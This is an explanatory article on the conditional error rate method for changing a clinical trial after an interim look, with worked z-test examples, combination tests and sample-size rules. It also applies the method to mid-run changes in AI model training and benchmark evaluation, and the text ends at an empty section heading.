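# Changing a study after interim results: the conditional error rate method in clinical trials and in AI training and evaluation

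## Interim looks, error rates and the parts of a training study

The conditional error rate method is a statistical procedure for changing a study partway through, after seeing some of the results, without raising the chance of reporting an effect that does not exist. Biostatisticians developed it for clinical trials, where the usual change is to enrol more patients than planned. AI developers often make similar changes, such as adding questions to a test that gave a close result, training a model for longer because its scores are still rising, or swapping some of the training data halfway through. Whether the method's guarantee covers these changes depends on what the study is testing and what counts as new evidence in it.

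### A trial with one interim look

Suppose a trial compares a new drug with a placebo in 200 patients, 100 in each arm. The null hypothesis is that the drug does no better than the placebo. To test it, a statistician calculates a z-score by subtracting the placebo arm's average outcome from the drug arm's and dividing by the standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. If the two treatments are equally good, z-scores follow the standard normal curve, and 2.5 per cent of such trials give a z-score above 1.96. The p-value is the probability of getting a z-score at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

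A one-sided test that rejects the null hypothesis whenever the z-score exceeds 1.96 has a Type I error rate of 0.025, which is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the drug works, and it depends on how well the drug works. With 100 patients in each arm and a true benefit of 0.4 standard deviations, power is about 0.81.

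Suppose the investigators hold an interim analysis, a look at the accumulating results before the study is complete, once they have data on the first 100 patients. The final z-score is a weighted sum of the score from those n₁ patients and the score from the n₂ who come later:

Z = √(n₁/N) · Z₁ + √(n₂/N) · Z₂, where N = n₁ + n₂

If n₂ is fixed beforehand, Z follows the standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, and 1.96 is the correct threshold for a 2.5 per cent false positive rate. Investigators who choose n₂ after seeing Z₁ also choose how much weight each stage gets in Z. If the first-stage result was favourable by chance, they can enrol only a few more patients, so that it keeps most of its weight. If it was unfavourable, they can enrol so many that it hardly counts. The probability that Z exceeds 1.96 under the null hypothesis is then no longer 2.5 per cent, even if every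 measurement is sound.

### The worst case

How much harm this does depends on the rule for choosing n₂. In 1995 Michael Proschan and Sally Hunsberger worked out the most harmful rule for a trial that keeps its two arms equal in size. Under this rule, the experimenter looks at the interim result and picks the n₂ that makes a false rejection most likely. *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* (Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr, 2015) gives a formula for that choice. With no limits on enrolment and an interim z-score Z₁ between 0 and 1.96, the total sample is N = n₁ · (1.96/Z₁)². Above 1.96, the experimenter stops at once and declares success. At zero or below, the experimenter enrols without end, so the early data lose their influence and the chance of a false rejection returns to the 0.025 of a new trial.

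The rule gives the figures below for the 200-patient trial. The last column shows the conditional error, which is the probability, given the data so far, that the original plan would end in rejection of the null hypothesis if that hypothesis is true.

| Interim z-score | Total patients under the worst-case rule | Chance of false rejection under that rule | Chance of false rejection with the planned 200 |
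|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | no limit | 0.025 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | about 1,540 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| 1.0 | 384 | 0.046 | 0.038 |
| 1.8 | 119 | 0.219 | 0.166 |
| 2.0 | 100 (stop now) | 1 | 0.220 |

The overall Type I error rate is the average of the third column over the distribution of interim scores under the null hypothesis. Scores at or below zero contribute 0.0125, scores between zero and 1.96 contribute 0.0241, and scores above 1.96 contribute 0.0250. The total is 0.0616, about two and a half times the nominal rate. For a nominal rate α with critical value z, the overall rate is α + ¼·exp(−z²/2).

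*Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials* (Graf, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) lists that figure alongside a higher maximum of 0.1064, which Graf and Bauer had published in 2011. The higher maximum applies if the experimenter may also change how new patients are divided between the arms. For example, if the early placebo patients happen to do badly and the experimenter then adds patients only to the drug arm, no later placebo results can offset that chance result.

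No real trial reaches these maxima. Both require unlimited enrolment after some interim results, and the second also requires the experimenter to know the true average outcome that the two arms share under the null hypothesis. Graf and colleagues point out that a large store of earlier data on the control treatment might give an approximate value. Even so, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, a draft international guideline released by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2025, warns that the Type I error rate "can be more than doubled" when the analysis ignores a sample-size change based on the interim effect.

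Some changes do not raise the false rejection rate, even with an ordinary test. In the table, after an interim score of 1.8, the chance of a false rejection is highest with a total of 119 patients, so adding patients to the planned 200 would lower it. In this trial, adding patients lowers that chance after any interim score above 1.39. At that score, conditional power, the probability that the trial will end in rejection if the effect seen so far is the true one, reaches 50 per cent. Broberg (2013), in *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size*, cites a 2004 proof that, in general, for normally distributed data, enlarging a trial whose conditional power exceeds 50 per cent protects the Type I error rate. Broberg also cites a 2011 paper that identified a range of interim results with conditional power below 50 per cent after which investigators can still enlarge the trial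 without inflating the error rate. Neither result covers investigators who shrink the trial, or who enlarge it after an interim result too weak to fall in that range.

Trials with several treatments bring in a second source of error. A trial of two drugs against one placebo has two null hypotheses, and the family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis among several tested. Graf and colleagues calculate that, with no correction for the second comparison, the worst case at a nominal 0.025 is 0.1058 for equal enlargement and 0.1701 when the allocation may change too. Dunnett's test, which raises the bar to allow for several comparisons with one control, brings these down to 0.0610 and 0.1037. Those are almost exactly the figures for a single drug, so the correction deals with the number of drugs and leaves the harm from the free choice of sample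 size where it was. (Closed testing, a way of testing hypotheses jointly as well as singly, can be joined to adaptive methods to deal with both.)

Investigators could keep the ordinary test and use a significance level strict enough for the worst case. Graf and colleagues worked this out for a trial that carries the better of two drugs into a second stage up to twice the size of the first. The nominal level would have to fall from 0.025 to 0.013, and keeping 80 per cent power would take about 20 per cent more patients per group. They recommend tests designed for adaptation instead.

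### Stopping early and looking blind

In a group sequential trial, the investigators fix the times of the looks and the bar at each one before they start. At each look they decide only whether to stop, and they can't freely choose a new sample size. The bars have to be higher than usual because repeated testing raises the Type I error rate. Testing the example trial against 1.96 at the halfway point and again at the end would give an error rate of about 0.042, and a bar of about 2.18 both times brings it back to 0.025.

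Sample-size re-estimation means choosing the remaining sample size anew after an interim analysis, and it can be blinded or unblinded. In a blinded re-estimation, investigators see the pooled outcomes without knowing which treatment each patient received. In *Adaptive designs in clinical trials*, Pallmann, Bedding and colleagues (2018) describe how this was done in the CARISA trial of the angina drug ranolazine. The investigators had calculated that they needed 462 patients, and raised that to 577 to allow for dropouts. A planned blinded look after 231 patients showed that exercise times varied much more between patients than they had assumed, so they raised the target to 810. The ordinary test stayed valid because the spread of the pooled outcomes reveals almost nothing about which arm is ahead.

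Żebrowska and colleagues considered investigators who also see a second outcome that the drug affects, such as a laboratory value. This outcome can reveal who is taking the drug, and if it does so completely, the worst-case error rate returns to 0.062, the same as with no blinding. They conclude that blinded re-estimation is safe when the investigators follow a binding rule written in advance, and that this safety does not extend to improvised changes.

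Unblinded re-estimation uses the interim estimate of the treatment effect. The worst-case figures apply to it in full, and it is the kind of re-estimation that needs a special test.

Peter Bauer published a method for adaptive trials in 1989. In 1994 he and Köhne followed it with a combination test, which merges separate p-values from each stage by a rule fixed in advance. In 1995 Proschan and Hunsberger measured how much changing a trial after an interim look can raise the false rejection rate, and proposed a remedy based on the conditional error. Lehmacher and Wassmer brought adaptive sample sizes into group sequential trials in 1999. Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer then showed, in 2001 and more generally in 2004, that investigators may make unplanned changes to the rest of a trial at any time, provided the risk of a false rejection, given the data so far, is no higher than under the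 original plan. Regulators have been more cautious, and the FDA draft covers only "prospectively planned" modifications. Graf and colleagues cite critics who see little advantage in adaptive designs over group sequential trials. In 2018 Pallmann and colleagues judged that practice was still well behind the statistical literature.

### The parts of an AI study

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A training run is one complete training of a model from a given recipe and random seed. The recipe covers the model's architecture, data and training settings. The seed is a number that starts the random number generator, and it typically determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the data. The token budget is the number of tokens on which the model is trained during a run. It was about 11 trillion for *SmolLM2* (2025), a small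 Hugging Face model with 1.7 billion parameters. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run.

The data mixture is the set of proportions in which training data come from different sources. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, define it as a list of non-negative weights, one for each source, that add up to one. Each weight is the probability of drawing the next piece of text from that source. The developer can set the weights once, before training (static mixing), or let them change from stage to stage, often in response to signals from the training itself (dynamic mixing).

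Developers usually measure the result with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a way of scoring the answers. Models normally generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Each try is called a repeated sample.

Developers routinely change a training run while it is under way. The team behind Marin, an open language-model project, describes its approach to a 32-billion-parameter model as making "evidence-driven changes mid-flight". The team divided its earlier 8-billion-parameter run into phases only in retrospect. After 2.7 trillion tokens it moved to new hardware and enlarged the batches of text by half, and at 3.78 trillion it added higher-quality data because its main source of text was running low. Neither change responded to a benchmark score, so both are less worrying to a statistician than the procedure in *SmolLM2*,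 where the developers adjusted the data mixture by hand at each stage according to performance at the previous one. An experiment in *MergeMix* (2026) comes closest to a planned interim analysis. The researchers recomputed the best mixture at exactly 50 per cent of training, from the checkpoint they had reached, and used it for the second half. The new mixture was so close to the original that the change made almost no difference to the scores.

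After seeing interim results, a developer may change the evaluation sample, the training budget or the data mixture. In each case, a trial statistician would want to know the null hypothesis and the unit of replication. The unit of replication is whatever a researcher must draw new ones of for new evidence to be independent. In the example trial, it is a patient.

**The evaluation sample.** A developer compares two finished models on 500 questions, sees a narrow lead and adds 500 more. The null hypothesis is that the leading model is no better than the other across the whole pool the questions are drawn from. The unit of replication is the question. Adding questions is the closest match to enrolling more patients, provided the new questions come from the same pool. Sampling more answers to the original 500 gives a more precise measure of how the models do on those questions, but no information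 about the rest of the pool.

**The training budget.** Here the claim is usually that recipe B trains better models than recipe A, and the null hypothesis is that it does not. The unit of replication is the whole training run, because a recipe gives a somewhat different model with every seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with only the seed changed. A benchmark of 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. Adding questions would reduce the sampling error but not the variation between runs.

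Run-to-run noise can be smaller than that. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter baseline had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5. On one grammar test, though, the effect of the method under study ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a single run could have suggested either that the method hurt or that it helped. Fixing part of the randomness does not reduce the noise much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small models in groups of five and found that the final loss (the model's prediction error) had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial parameters and the data order varied, and 0.0076 when only the initial parameters did. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also found that benchmark accuracy varied substantially across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter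 model, even with the data order fixed.

Whole training runs are expensive, so researchers look for substitutes. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took one checkpoint at 90 per cent of training and finished it three times on different data. The average score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. But the three models shared their initial parameters and the first 90 per cent of training, so the figure reflects only variation in the last tenth of one run and probably understates how much three separate runs would have differed. Extending a run also adds tokens without adding to the number of runs. It may change the null hypothesis too, since a recipe that is better at 100 billion tokens may not be better at 200 billion.

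**The data mixture.** A patient who joins a trial after the interim analysis normally gets the same drug as earlier patients. A model whose data mixture changes halfway through training has, in effect, had two treatments in sequence, so its final score cannot test a null hypothesis about either one alone. The score can be evidence about the whole schedule, including the rule the developer used to decide to switch. Each replicate is therefore a new run from the beginning, with a new seed and the same rule applied to its own interim results. To replicate *SmolLM2*, people would have to adjust the proportions by hand again, and they might well choose different ones.

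## How to compute the conditional error and redesign the rest of a study

In a clinical trial, new evidence means new patients, so the conditional error method is easiest to follow there. It has five steps.

1. Before the trial starts, the investigators fix a null hypothesis, a significance level α, and a complete plan (sample size, looks and final test) that rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most α.
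2. They look at the interim data.
3. They compute the conditional error A, the chance of a false rejection that the original plan still has at that point.
4. They redesign the rest of the trial as they see fit, and write down the new sample size and the new test before any further results arrive.
5. They test the null hypothesis on the new patients alone, at significance level A, and reject it if the new p-value is A or less.

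The early patients' results affect the final decision only through the conditional error, A. If those results favoured the drug, A is large and the trial can succeed with a weaker result from the new patients. The final test must use only the new patients, because a test at level A that pooled both groups would count the early patients twice.

### Why the error rate stays at α

Suppose the null hypothesis is true. Write P₀ and E₀ for probabilities and averages in that case, and D for the interim data. The overall error rate is the chance of a false rejection after each possible interim result, averaged over all of them:

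P₀(redesigned trial rejects) = E₀[ P₀(new test rejects | D) ]

The new test has significance level A, so the chance inside the brackets is never more than A:

E₀[ P₀(new test rejects | D) ] ≤ E₀[A]

And A is the original plan's own chance of a false rejection after each interim result, so its average is the original plan's error rate:

E₀[A] = P₀(original plan rejects) ≤ α

In the 200-patient trial with a look at the halfway point, interim z-scores below zero contribute 0.0003 to the average of A, scores between zero and 1.96 contribute 0.0162, and scores above 1.96 contribute 0.0085. These contributions add up to 0.025. Under the worst-case rule for choosing the sample size, the total is 0.0616.

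The proof holds however the investigators chose the new design. Koning and van Meer (2025) give the same argument in *Anytime Validity is Free* and point out that investigators could even stop enrolling and reject the null hypothesis at random with probability A. The overall error rate would still be α. A is therefore the false-positive risk that the original plan had left at the interim, and the investigators can use it for any test they like. Testing new patients is better than rejecting at random because, if the drug works, it will lead to rejection with probability greater than A.

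### The formula for a z-test

Suppose the investigators have data on a fraction t of the planned patients, with an interim score of z₁. The final score under the original plan will be √t·z₁ + √(1−t)·Z₂, where Z₂ is the score that the remaining patients give on their own. The plan ends in rejection if this sum exceeds the critical value z_crit, which happens when

Z₂ > (z_crit − √t·z₁) / √(1−t)

If the drug and the placebo are equally good, Z₂ follows the standard normal curve whatever z₁ was. The conditional error is therefore

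A = 1 − Φ( (z_crit − √t·z₁) / √(1−t) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. (In Excel, Φ(x) is NORM.S.DIST(x,TRUE).) Conditional power comes from the same calculation with an assumed benefit in place of no benefit.

If α = 0.025, then z_crit is 1.960. Suppose the interim score is 1.2 at the halfway point. Then √0.5 · 1.2 is 0.849, and (1.960 − 0.849)/0.707 is 1.572. A is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.572, which is 0.058. The investigators may now enrol 100 more patients, as planned, or 400, or 1,000. In each case they reject the null hypothesis if the new patients alone give a z-score above 1.572.

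The conditional error depends on when the interim look takes place as well as on the score. A score of 1.2 gives a conditional error of 0.058 after 100 of the 200 patients, 0.033 after 150 and 0.005 after 180, because fewer patients remain whose results could raise the final score above 1.96.

An ordinary z-test can raise the chance of a false rejection if investigators change the sample size after an interim result. Suppose the interim score is 0.5 at the halfway point. Then A is 0.0115, and the new patients' score must exceed 2.272. If the investigators enrol 400 new patients instead of 100 and run an ordinary z-test on all 500, the early patients, whose results were disappointing, make up a fifth of the total instead of half. The new patients' score then needs to exceed only (1.960 − √0.2 · 0.5)/√0.8 = 1.941. Given the interim result, the chance of a false rejection is 0.026, more than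 twice the 0.0115 that the original plan allowed.

After an interim score of 1.2, the same enlargement does no harm. The ordinary test on 500 patients has a conditional error of 0.056, slightly below the permitted 0.058. Broberg derives the score at which the ordinary test becomes safe:

z_crit · (√(1−q) − √(1−t)) / (√t·√(1−q) − √q·√(1−t))

where q is the early patients' share of the enlarged total. With t = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the result is 1.16. Below that score, the ordinary test would exceed the conditional error, and the investigators need the new test at level A.

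In a group sequential trial, the final bar replaces z_crit. *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (Anderson and Pedley, 2026) gives the score the second stage must reach as (b₂ − w₁z₁)/w₂, where b₂ is the final bar, w₁ is √t and w₂ is √(1−t). With a bar of 2.18 at both looks, an interim score of 1.2 leaves a conditional error of 0.030. This is lower than 0.058 because the plan has already used some of its error rate on the chance to stop early. If several looks remain, A is the chance of crossing any of the remaining bars, and investigators need software to compute it.

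A trial that has reached its planned end without rejecting the null hypothesis has a conditional error of zero, because the original plan can no longer reject. Under this method, no further data can lead to a rejection, even if the final score was 1.9. Proschan and Hunsberger's 1995 design does permit an extension when the p-value at the planned end is small but not significant, because the investigators plan for the extension from the start and accept a stricter threshold for success at the planned end.

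### Combination tests

A two-stage combination test computes one p-value, p₁, from the first-stage patients and another, p₂, only from patients who join later. Bauer and Köhne's 1994 method rejects the null hypothesis if the product p₁ · p₂ is at most a constant c. This is Fisher's product rule, which statisticians had already used to combine the results of separate studies.

If the null hypothesis is true and the two p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability that their product is at most c is c − c·ln(c). Setting this equal to 0.025 gives c = 0.0038. Vandemeulebroecke (2022), in *Introduction*, a training course on adaptive trials, presents the rule as a curve. Its height at each first-stage p-value p₁ is the conditional error, c/p₁, which is the largest second-stage p-value that still leads to rejection. The area under the curve is α.

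The investigators can also set limits for stopping at the interim. Suppose they commit to stopping without a rejection whenever p₁ exceeds 0.5. This prevents the false rejections that could have followed if they had continued, so they can reject at the interim when p₁ is 0.0102 or less, instead of 0.0038 or less, and still keep the overall error rate at 0.025. But if p₁ is 0.6 and they continue anyway, the error rate is no longer 0.025.

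Lehmacher and Wassmer's inverse normal rule turns each p-value back into a z-score and takes a weighted sum. It rejects the null hypothesis if

w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ ≥ z_crit, where w₁² + w₂² = 1

The investigators must fix the weights in advance. If the null hypothesis is true, the sum follows the standard normal curve for any fixed weights, however many patients the second stage has. Cui, Hung and Wang proposed the same solution in 1999, taking the weights from the planned sample sizes. In the 200-patient trial, both weights are √0.5, and they stay the same if the second stage grows to 400 patients.

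Rearranging the inequality gives z₂ ≥ (z_crit − w₁·z₁)/w₂, which is the threshold in the formula for A. The inverse normal rule with planned weights and the conditional error of the planned z-test therefore lead to the same decision. The table shows this check for a second stage of 400 patients, and its last column gives the ordinary z-score for all 500.

| Interim z-score | z-score of 400 new patients | New p-value | Conditional error A | Sum with preset weights | Ordinary pooled z-score |
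|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.055 | 0.058 (reject) | 1.98 (reject) | 1.97 (reject) |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.067 | 0.058 | 1.91 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.018 | 0.0115 | 1.84 | 2.10 (reject) |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.008 | 0.0115 (reject) | 2.05 (reject) | 2.37 (reject) |

In the third row, the ordinary test rejects the null hypothesis and the valid procedures do not.

The enlarged trial loses some power under the preset weights, because each new patient has half as much influence on the sum as each early patient, although their measurements are equally informative. Vandemeulebroecke describes "a curious debate" among statisticians over how much this loss matters, and advises trialists to weigh it against the freedom they gain. Anderson and Pedley also cover tests that give every patient equal weight, but these protect the error rate only if the investigators accept restrictions on when they may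 enlarge the trial.

Fisher's product and the inverse normal rule divide the same 0.025 differently among the possible interim results:

| Interim z-score | First-stage p-value | A, inverse normal rule with equal weights | A, Fisher's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 0.0005 | 0.0055 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 1.2 | 0.115 | 0.058 | 0.033 |
| 2.0 | 0.023 | 0.220 | 0.167 |
| 2.8 | 0.003 | 0.511 | 1 (reject now) |

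Fisher's product gives a larger A after a poor start, and it lets investigators declare success immediately when the interim score is above 2.67. The inverse normal rule gives a larger A after moderately good results. It becomes the ordinary z-test if the investigators change nothing, which is the main reason Vandemeulebroecke gives for its popularity. Investigators have to choose between the rules before they see any data, because if they waited and took whichever value of A was larger, the average of A would be above 0.025.

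### Other conditional error functions

A conditional error function assigns a value of A to every possible interim result. Posch and Bauer showed in 1999 that several adaptive designs amount to choosing such a function. Investigators can also define their own, as long as its values lie between 0 and 1 and average no more than α when p₁ is uniformly distributed.

That is enough if the drug and the placebo are exactly equal. But the null hypothesis in the example trial is that the drug does no better than the placebo, which includes drugs that do worse. A harmful drug tends to produce large first-stage p-values, so if the function rises anywhere as p₁ increases, it may have a higher chance of false success than one with no effect.

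In *Optimal monotone conditional error functions*, Brannath, zur Verth and colleagues (2024) found this fault in a function designed to minimise the average sample size. In their example, with a nominal error rate of 0.05 and 20 patients per arm in the first stage, the error rate was 0.050 for a drug with no effect, 0.059 for a drug a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the control, and 0.062 for a drug half a standard deviation worse. The inverse normal rule with equal weights had error rates of 0.014 and 0.003 for the same two harmful drugs. Brannath and colleagues prove that a function avoids the problem if it never rises with p₁, and they give a method for flattening any rising parts. The z-test formula, Fisher's product and the inverse normal rule already meet this requirement.

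### The condition on the new p-value

Step 5 works only if a test at level A really has a false rejection rate of at most A after the interim result that occurred. This is the conditional validity of the second stage: under the null hypothesis, and given all that was known at the interim, the second-stage p-value is no more likely to be small than a uniform random number. In symbols,

P₀(p₂ ≤ u | everything known at the interim) ≤ u, for every u between 0 and 1

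Biostatisticians call a closely related condition "p-clud" ("p-value conditionally larger than uniformly distributed"). *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) states it conditional on the first-stage p-value alone, which is enough for the proof of a combination test. The stricter version is safer to check in practice, because investigators usually see more than a p-value at an interim look, and anything they see may influence the new design.

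p₂ need not depend on the early data, even though those data determined the number of new patients. *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs* (Jobjörnsson, Schaak and colleagues, 2021) explains why. The average of n₂ new observations varies more when n₂ is small, but the z-score divides that average by its standard error, which changes with n₂ in the same way. If the null hypothesis is true, the z-score of the new patients therefore follows the standard normal curve whatever n₂ the investigators choose.

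The same reasoning applies to some changes in who takes part. *Adaptive enrichment trials* considers trials that, after the interim look, may restrict enrolment to a subgroup such as patients with a particular biomarker. If the drug has no effect in that subgroup, the subgroup's second-stage score is standard normal whether or not the trial restricts enrolment, because the new patients are independent of the earlier ones and the test accounts for their number.

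The condition holds if the stages are independent and each p-value is valid by itself. According to *Adaptive seamless clinical trials using early outcomes for treatment or subgroup selection*, it often holds only approximately with real data, because many p-values rely on approximations that improve as samples grow. It can fail outright, for example when patients who joined before the interim look are still being followed after it.

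A is harder to calculate when it depends on an unknown quantity. The z-test formula assumes that the investigators know the standard deviation of the outcomes. If they have to estimate it, the chance that the original plan would reject depends on the true standard deviation, so there is no single value of A to compute. *Adaptive Dunnett Tests based on conditional-rejection-probabilities* (Gutjahr, 2015) gives the general requirement that the new test's conditional error must not exceed the original test's for any value the unknown quantity could take. Gutjahr applies this to trials of several drugs against one control, where the unknown quantity is the true average outcome in the control group. In some cases, a formula gives a new test whose conditional error equals the original's for every possible control average. In others, no exact match exists, and the new test has to use slightly less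 conditional error than the original allowed.

A combination test avoids much of this difficulty because the investigators fix the function of p₁ in advance and then need only a valid p-value from each stage. For normally distributed outcomes, an ordinary t-test on each stage's patients gives one.

### Looks that nobody planned

Combination tests assume that the investigators know when the first stage will end. In 2001 Müller and Schäfer showed how to make any group sequential plan adaptive, so that it can be changed after every interim analysis. Their 2004 paper, *A general statistical principle for changing a design any time*, removed the need for a planned analysis. Investigators may carry out steps 2 to 5 at any time, computing A from the plan then in force. They may change the remaining sample size, add, remove or move looks, change how much of the error rate each look uses, or switch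 to another test statistic.

An unplanned look uses up none of the error rate. Unlike repeated testing, which raises the error rate, it gives the investigators no chance to declare success. They can only learn the value of A, and if they then carry on as planned, the trial ends exactly as it would have if they had never looked.

Nor does it matter if the data prompted the look. Koning and van Meer follow A as results accumulate and prove that its average under the null hypothesis is still at most α at whatever moment the investigators choose to stop, provided that they use only the data in hand to choose it. (The same fact connects the method to e-values, another tool for studies with no fixed end.)

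A value of A close to 1 is not enough to reject the null hypothesis. In a simulated z-test with 100 planned observations, Koning and van Meer found that A was above 0.999 from the 78th observation onwards, but the last few observations could in principle still have reversed the result. Investigators who want to stop at such a point can use a rule proposed by Lan and colleagues in 1982 and reject the null hypothesis as soon as A exceeds a limit γ fixed in advance. The error rate is then at most α/γ, which is about 0.028 for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.9.

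Some trial protocols include both methods. The ELAIN trial compared early and late dialysis in critically ill patients with acute kidney injury. Its protocol, *Early versus late initiation of renal replacement therapy in critically ill patients*, set an overall significance level of 0.05, with 0.0052 for the interim analysis and 0.0480 for the final one. After the interim analysis, the investigators could use the inverse normal rule with equal weights to recalculate the number of deaths needed for the final analysis, and Müller and Schäfer's principle to change the number and timing of later analyses.

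### Changing the plan more than once

After a redesign, the rest of the trial is a study with a fixed plan and a fixed significance level, A, so the investigators can apply the method again. Suppose that after the interim score of 1.2 they plan for 400 new patients and a bar of 1.572. They look again after 200 of those patients, whose data alone give a z-score of 1.0. The formula gives a threshold of (1.572 − √0.5 · 1.0)/√0.5 = 1.223, and the new conditional error is 0.111. They may now replace the plan for the last 200 patients with another design that tests only the patients who join after the second look, using a significance level of 0.111. The 300 earlier patients, from both parts of the trial, affect the final test only through that level.

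*Recursive combination tests* (Brannath, Posch and Bauer, 2002) gives the equivalent procedure for p-values. At each look, the investigators use everything they have learned to design the next stage and decide whether it will be the last. If it won't be the last, they choose a combination test for the next stage and everything after it, with the current conditional error as its significance level. The number of stages doesn't have to be fixed in advance. The error rate stays within its planned limit as long as the average of each new conditional error, given the results so far, is no higher than the previous conditional error.

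### What to fix and what to leave open

Before the first patient enrols, the investigators must fix the null hypothesis, α, and the design and test of the first stage. They also need either a complete plan for the whole trial, from which they can calculate A at any time, or a combination rule with its weights and stopping limits. Without either, they cannot work out A afterwards, because the different plans they might have followed give different values. At each change, they must fix the next sample size and test before new results come in. According to Brannath and Fischer, investigators who want the option of further changes must also specify how the next conditional error will depend on the new data.

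Investigators don't have to specify the rule for making changes in advance. Brannath, Gutjahr and Bauer (2011), in *Probabilistic Foundation of Confirmatory Adaptive Designs*, proved that the mathematics requires no restriction on this rule. Jobjörnsson and colleagues note that investigators may also use information from outside the trial, such as another study's results. The investigators don't need to work out what they would have done after a different interim result, because conditional validity concerns only the design they adopt after the result they saw. Regulators ask for more than the mathematics requires, and Vandemeulebroecke reports that health authorities view cuts in sample size more critically than increases.

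Müller and Schäfer's list of permitted changes includes the outcome measure, but changing it limits what a rejection shows. Suppose the first stage of a trial measures blood pressure and the second measures survival. The error rate remains at α for the null hypothesis that the drug improves neither. Rejecting that hypothesis supports the claim that the drug improves at least one of them, but does not establish which.

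## How to choose the new sample size

The conditional error sets the significance level for testing the new patients' results, but the investigators choose how many new patients to enroll. Their choice affects the cost of the trial and its chance of success if the drug works, but not the risk of a false positive.

### Conditional power

Investigators commonly choose the number by conditional power, the probability that the trial will end in rejection, given the data so far, if the drug's true benefit has a stated size. For n₂ new patients split equally between the arms and a true benefit of δ standard deviations,

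conditional power = Φ( δ·√n₂/2 − z_A )

where z_A is the bar for the new patients (1.572 after an interim score of 1.2 in the 200-patient trial).

An interim score of 1.2 from 100 patients corresponds to an observed benefit of 0.24 standard deviations, well short of the 0.4 in the original power calculation. If 0.24 is the true benefit, the planned 100 new patients give a conditional power of Φ(1.2 − 1.572), or about 36 per cent. The number needed for 80 per cent is

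n₂ = 4·(z_A + 0.842)² / δ²

where 0.842 is the score below which 80 per cent of the standard normal curve lies. This comes to 405 patients, about four times the planned second stage. If the true benefit is 0.4 after all, the planned 100 patients give 67 per cent and 146 are enough for 80 per cent.

So a great deal depends on δ, and 100 patients are too few to estimate it precisely. The estimate of 0.24 has a standard error of 0.2, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is −0.15 to 0.63. With 405 new patients, the trial has a 99 per cent chance of success if the true benefit is 0.4 and a 29 per cent chance if it is 0.1.

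The table shows how the answer moves with the interim score.

| Interim z-score | Observed benefit | Conditional power with 100 new patients, observed benefit true | New patients for 80%, observed benefit true | New patients for 80%, benefit of 0.4 true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 12% | 1,237 | 198 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 22% | 683 | 171 |
| 1.2 | 0.24 | 36% | 405 | 146 |
| 1.4 | 0.28 | 51% | 250 | 123 |
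| 1.6 | 0.32 | 67% | 159 | 102 |

The fourth column falls much faster than the fifth because a better interim score lowers the threshold that the new patients' results must reach and, in the fourth column only, also raises the benefit that the investigators assume for those patients. With the planned second stage, conditional power is Φ(2z₁ − 2.772) under the observed benefit and Φ(z₁ − 0.772) under a benefit of 0.4. Peter Bauer and Franz König criticised this double use of the interim estimate in 2006.

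Chance alone can therefore change the sample size greatly. If the true benefit is 0.24, half of all such trials would have an interim score between 0.53 and 1.87. The formula gives more than 3,400 new patients for a score of 0.53 and fewer than 90 for a score of 1.87.

Kunzmann, Grayling and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Power and Friends*, compare three ways to estimate conditional power. Investigators can assume the observed benefit, assume the planned one, or average over plausible benefits, weighted by how credible each is given earlier evidence and the interim data. Kunzmann and colleagues recommend the average, which is called predictive power. If the investigators in the example trial had started with a normal distribution for the benefit, centred on 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, predictive power after a score of 1.2 would be about 51 per cent, between the other two figures.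 In Kunzmann and colleagues' own example, a trial with an interim analysis after 26 of 79 patients, the estimate from the observed benefit was the most erratic of the three. The estimate from the planned benefit did well if the drug was about as good as planned, and badly if it was much worse.

### The promising zone

Mehta and Pocock (2011), in *Adaptive increase in sample size when interim results are promising*, proposed enlarging a trial only after middling interim results. Jennison (2024), in *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation*, sets out the rule for their first example, a schizophrenia trial. The sample size stays as planned if conditional power under the observed benefit is below 36.5 per cent (unfavourable) or at least 80 per cent (favourable). If conditional power is between these limits (the promising zone), the investigators enlarge the trial until conditional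 power reaches 80 per cent or the trial reaches twice its planned size. They use the ordinary test at the end.

That test stays valid because enlarging a trial gives the early results less weight, and inside the zone those results were good enough that reducing their weight makes it harder to reject the null hypothesis. In the 200-patient trial with a limit of 400, after an interim score of 1.5, the original plan would reject the null hypothesis if data from the remaining patients gave a score above 1.272. If the investigators enlarge the trial to 400, the early patients make up a quarter of the total instead of half, and the ordinary test needs a score of 1.397 from the new ones. This higher threshold lowers the false-positive risk. Broberg's formula puts the lowest safe interim score for this enlargement at 1.204, where conditional power is 35.8 per cent. The zone for this trial runs from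 that score to 1.807.

The score of 1.2 is therefore just below the cutoff. The rule gives 100 new patients after a score of 1.20 and 300 after a score of 1.21, although the evidence for the drug is practically the same.

### Efficiency against flexibility

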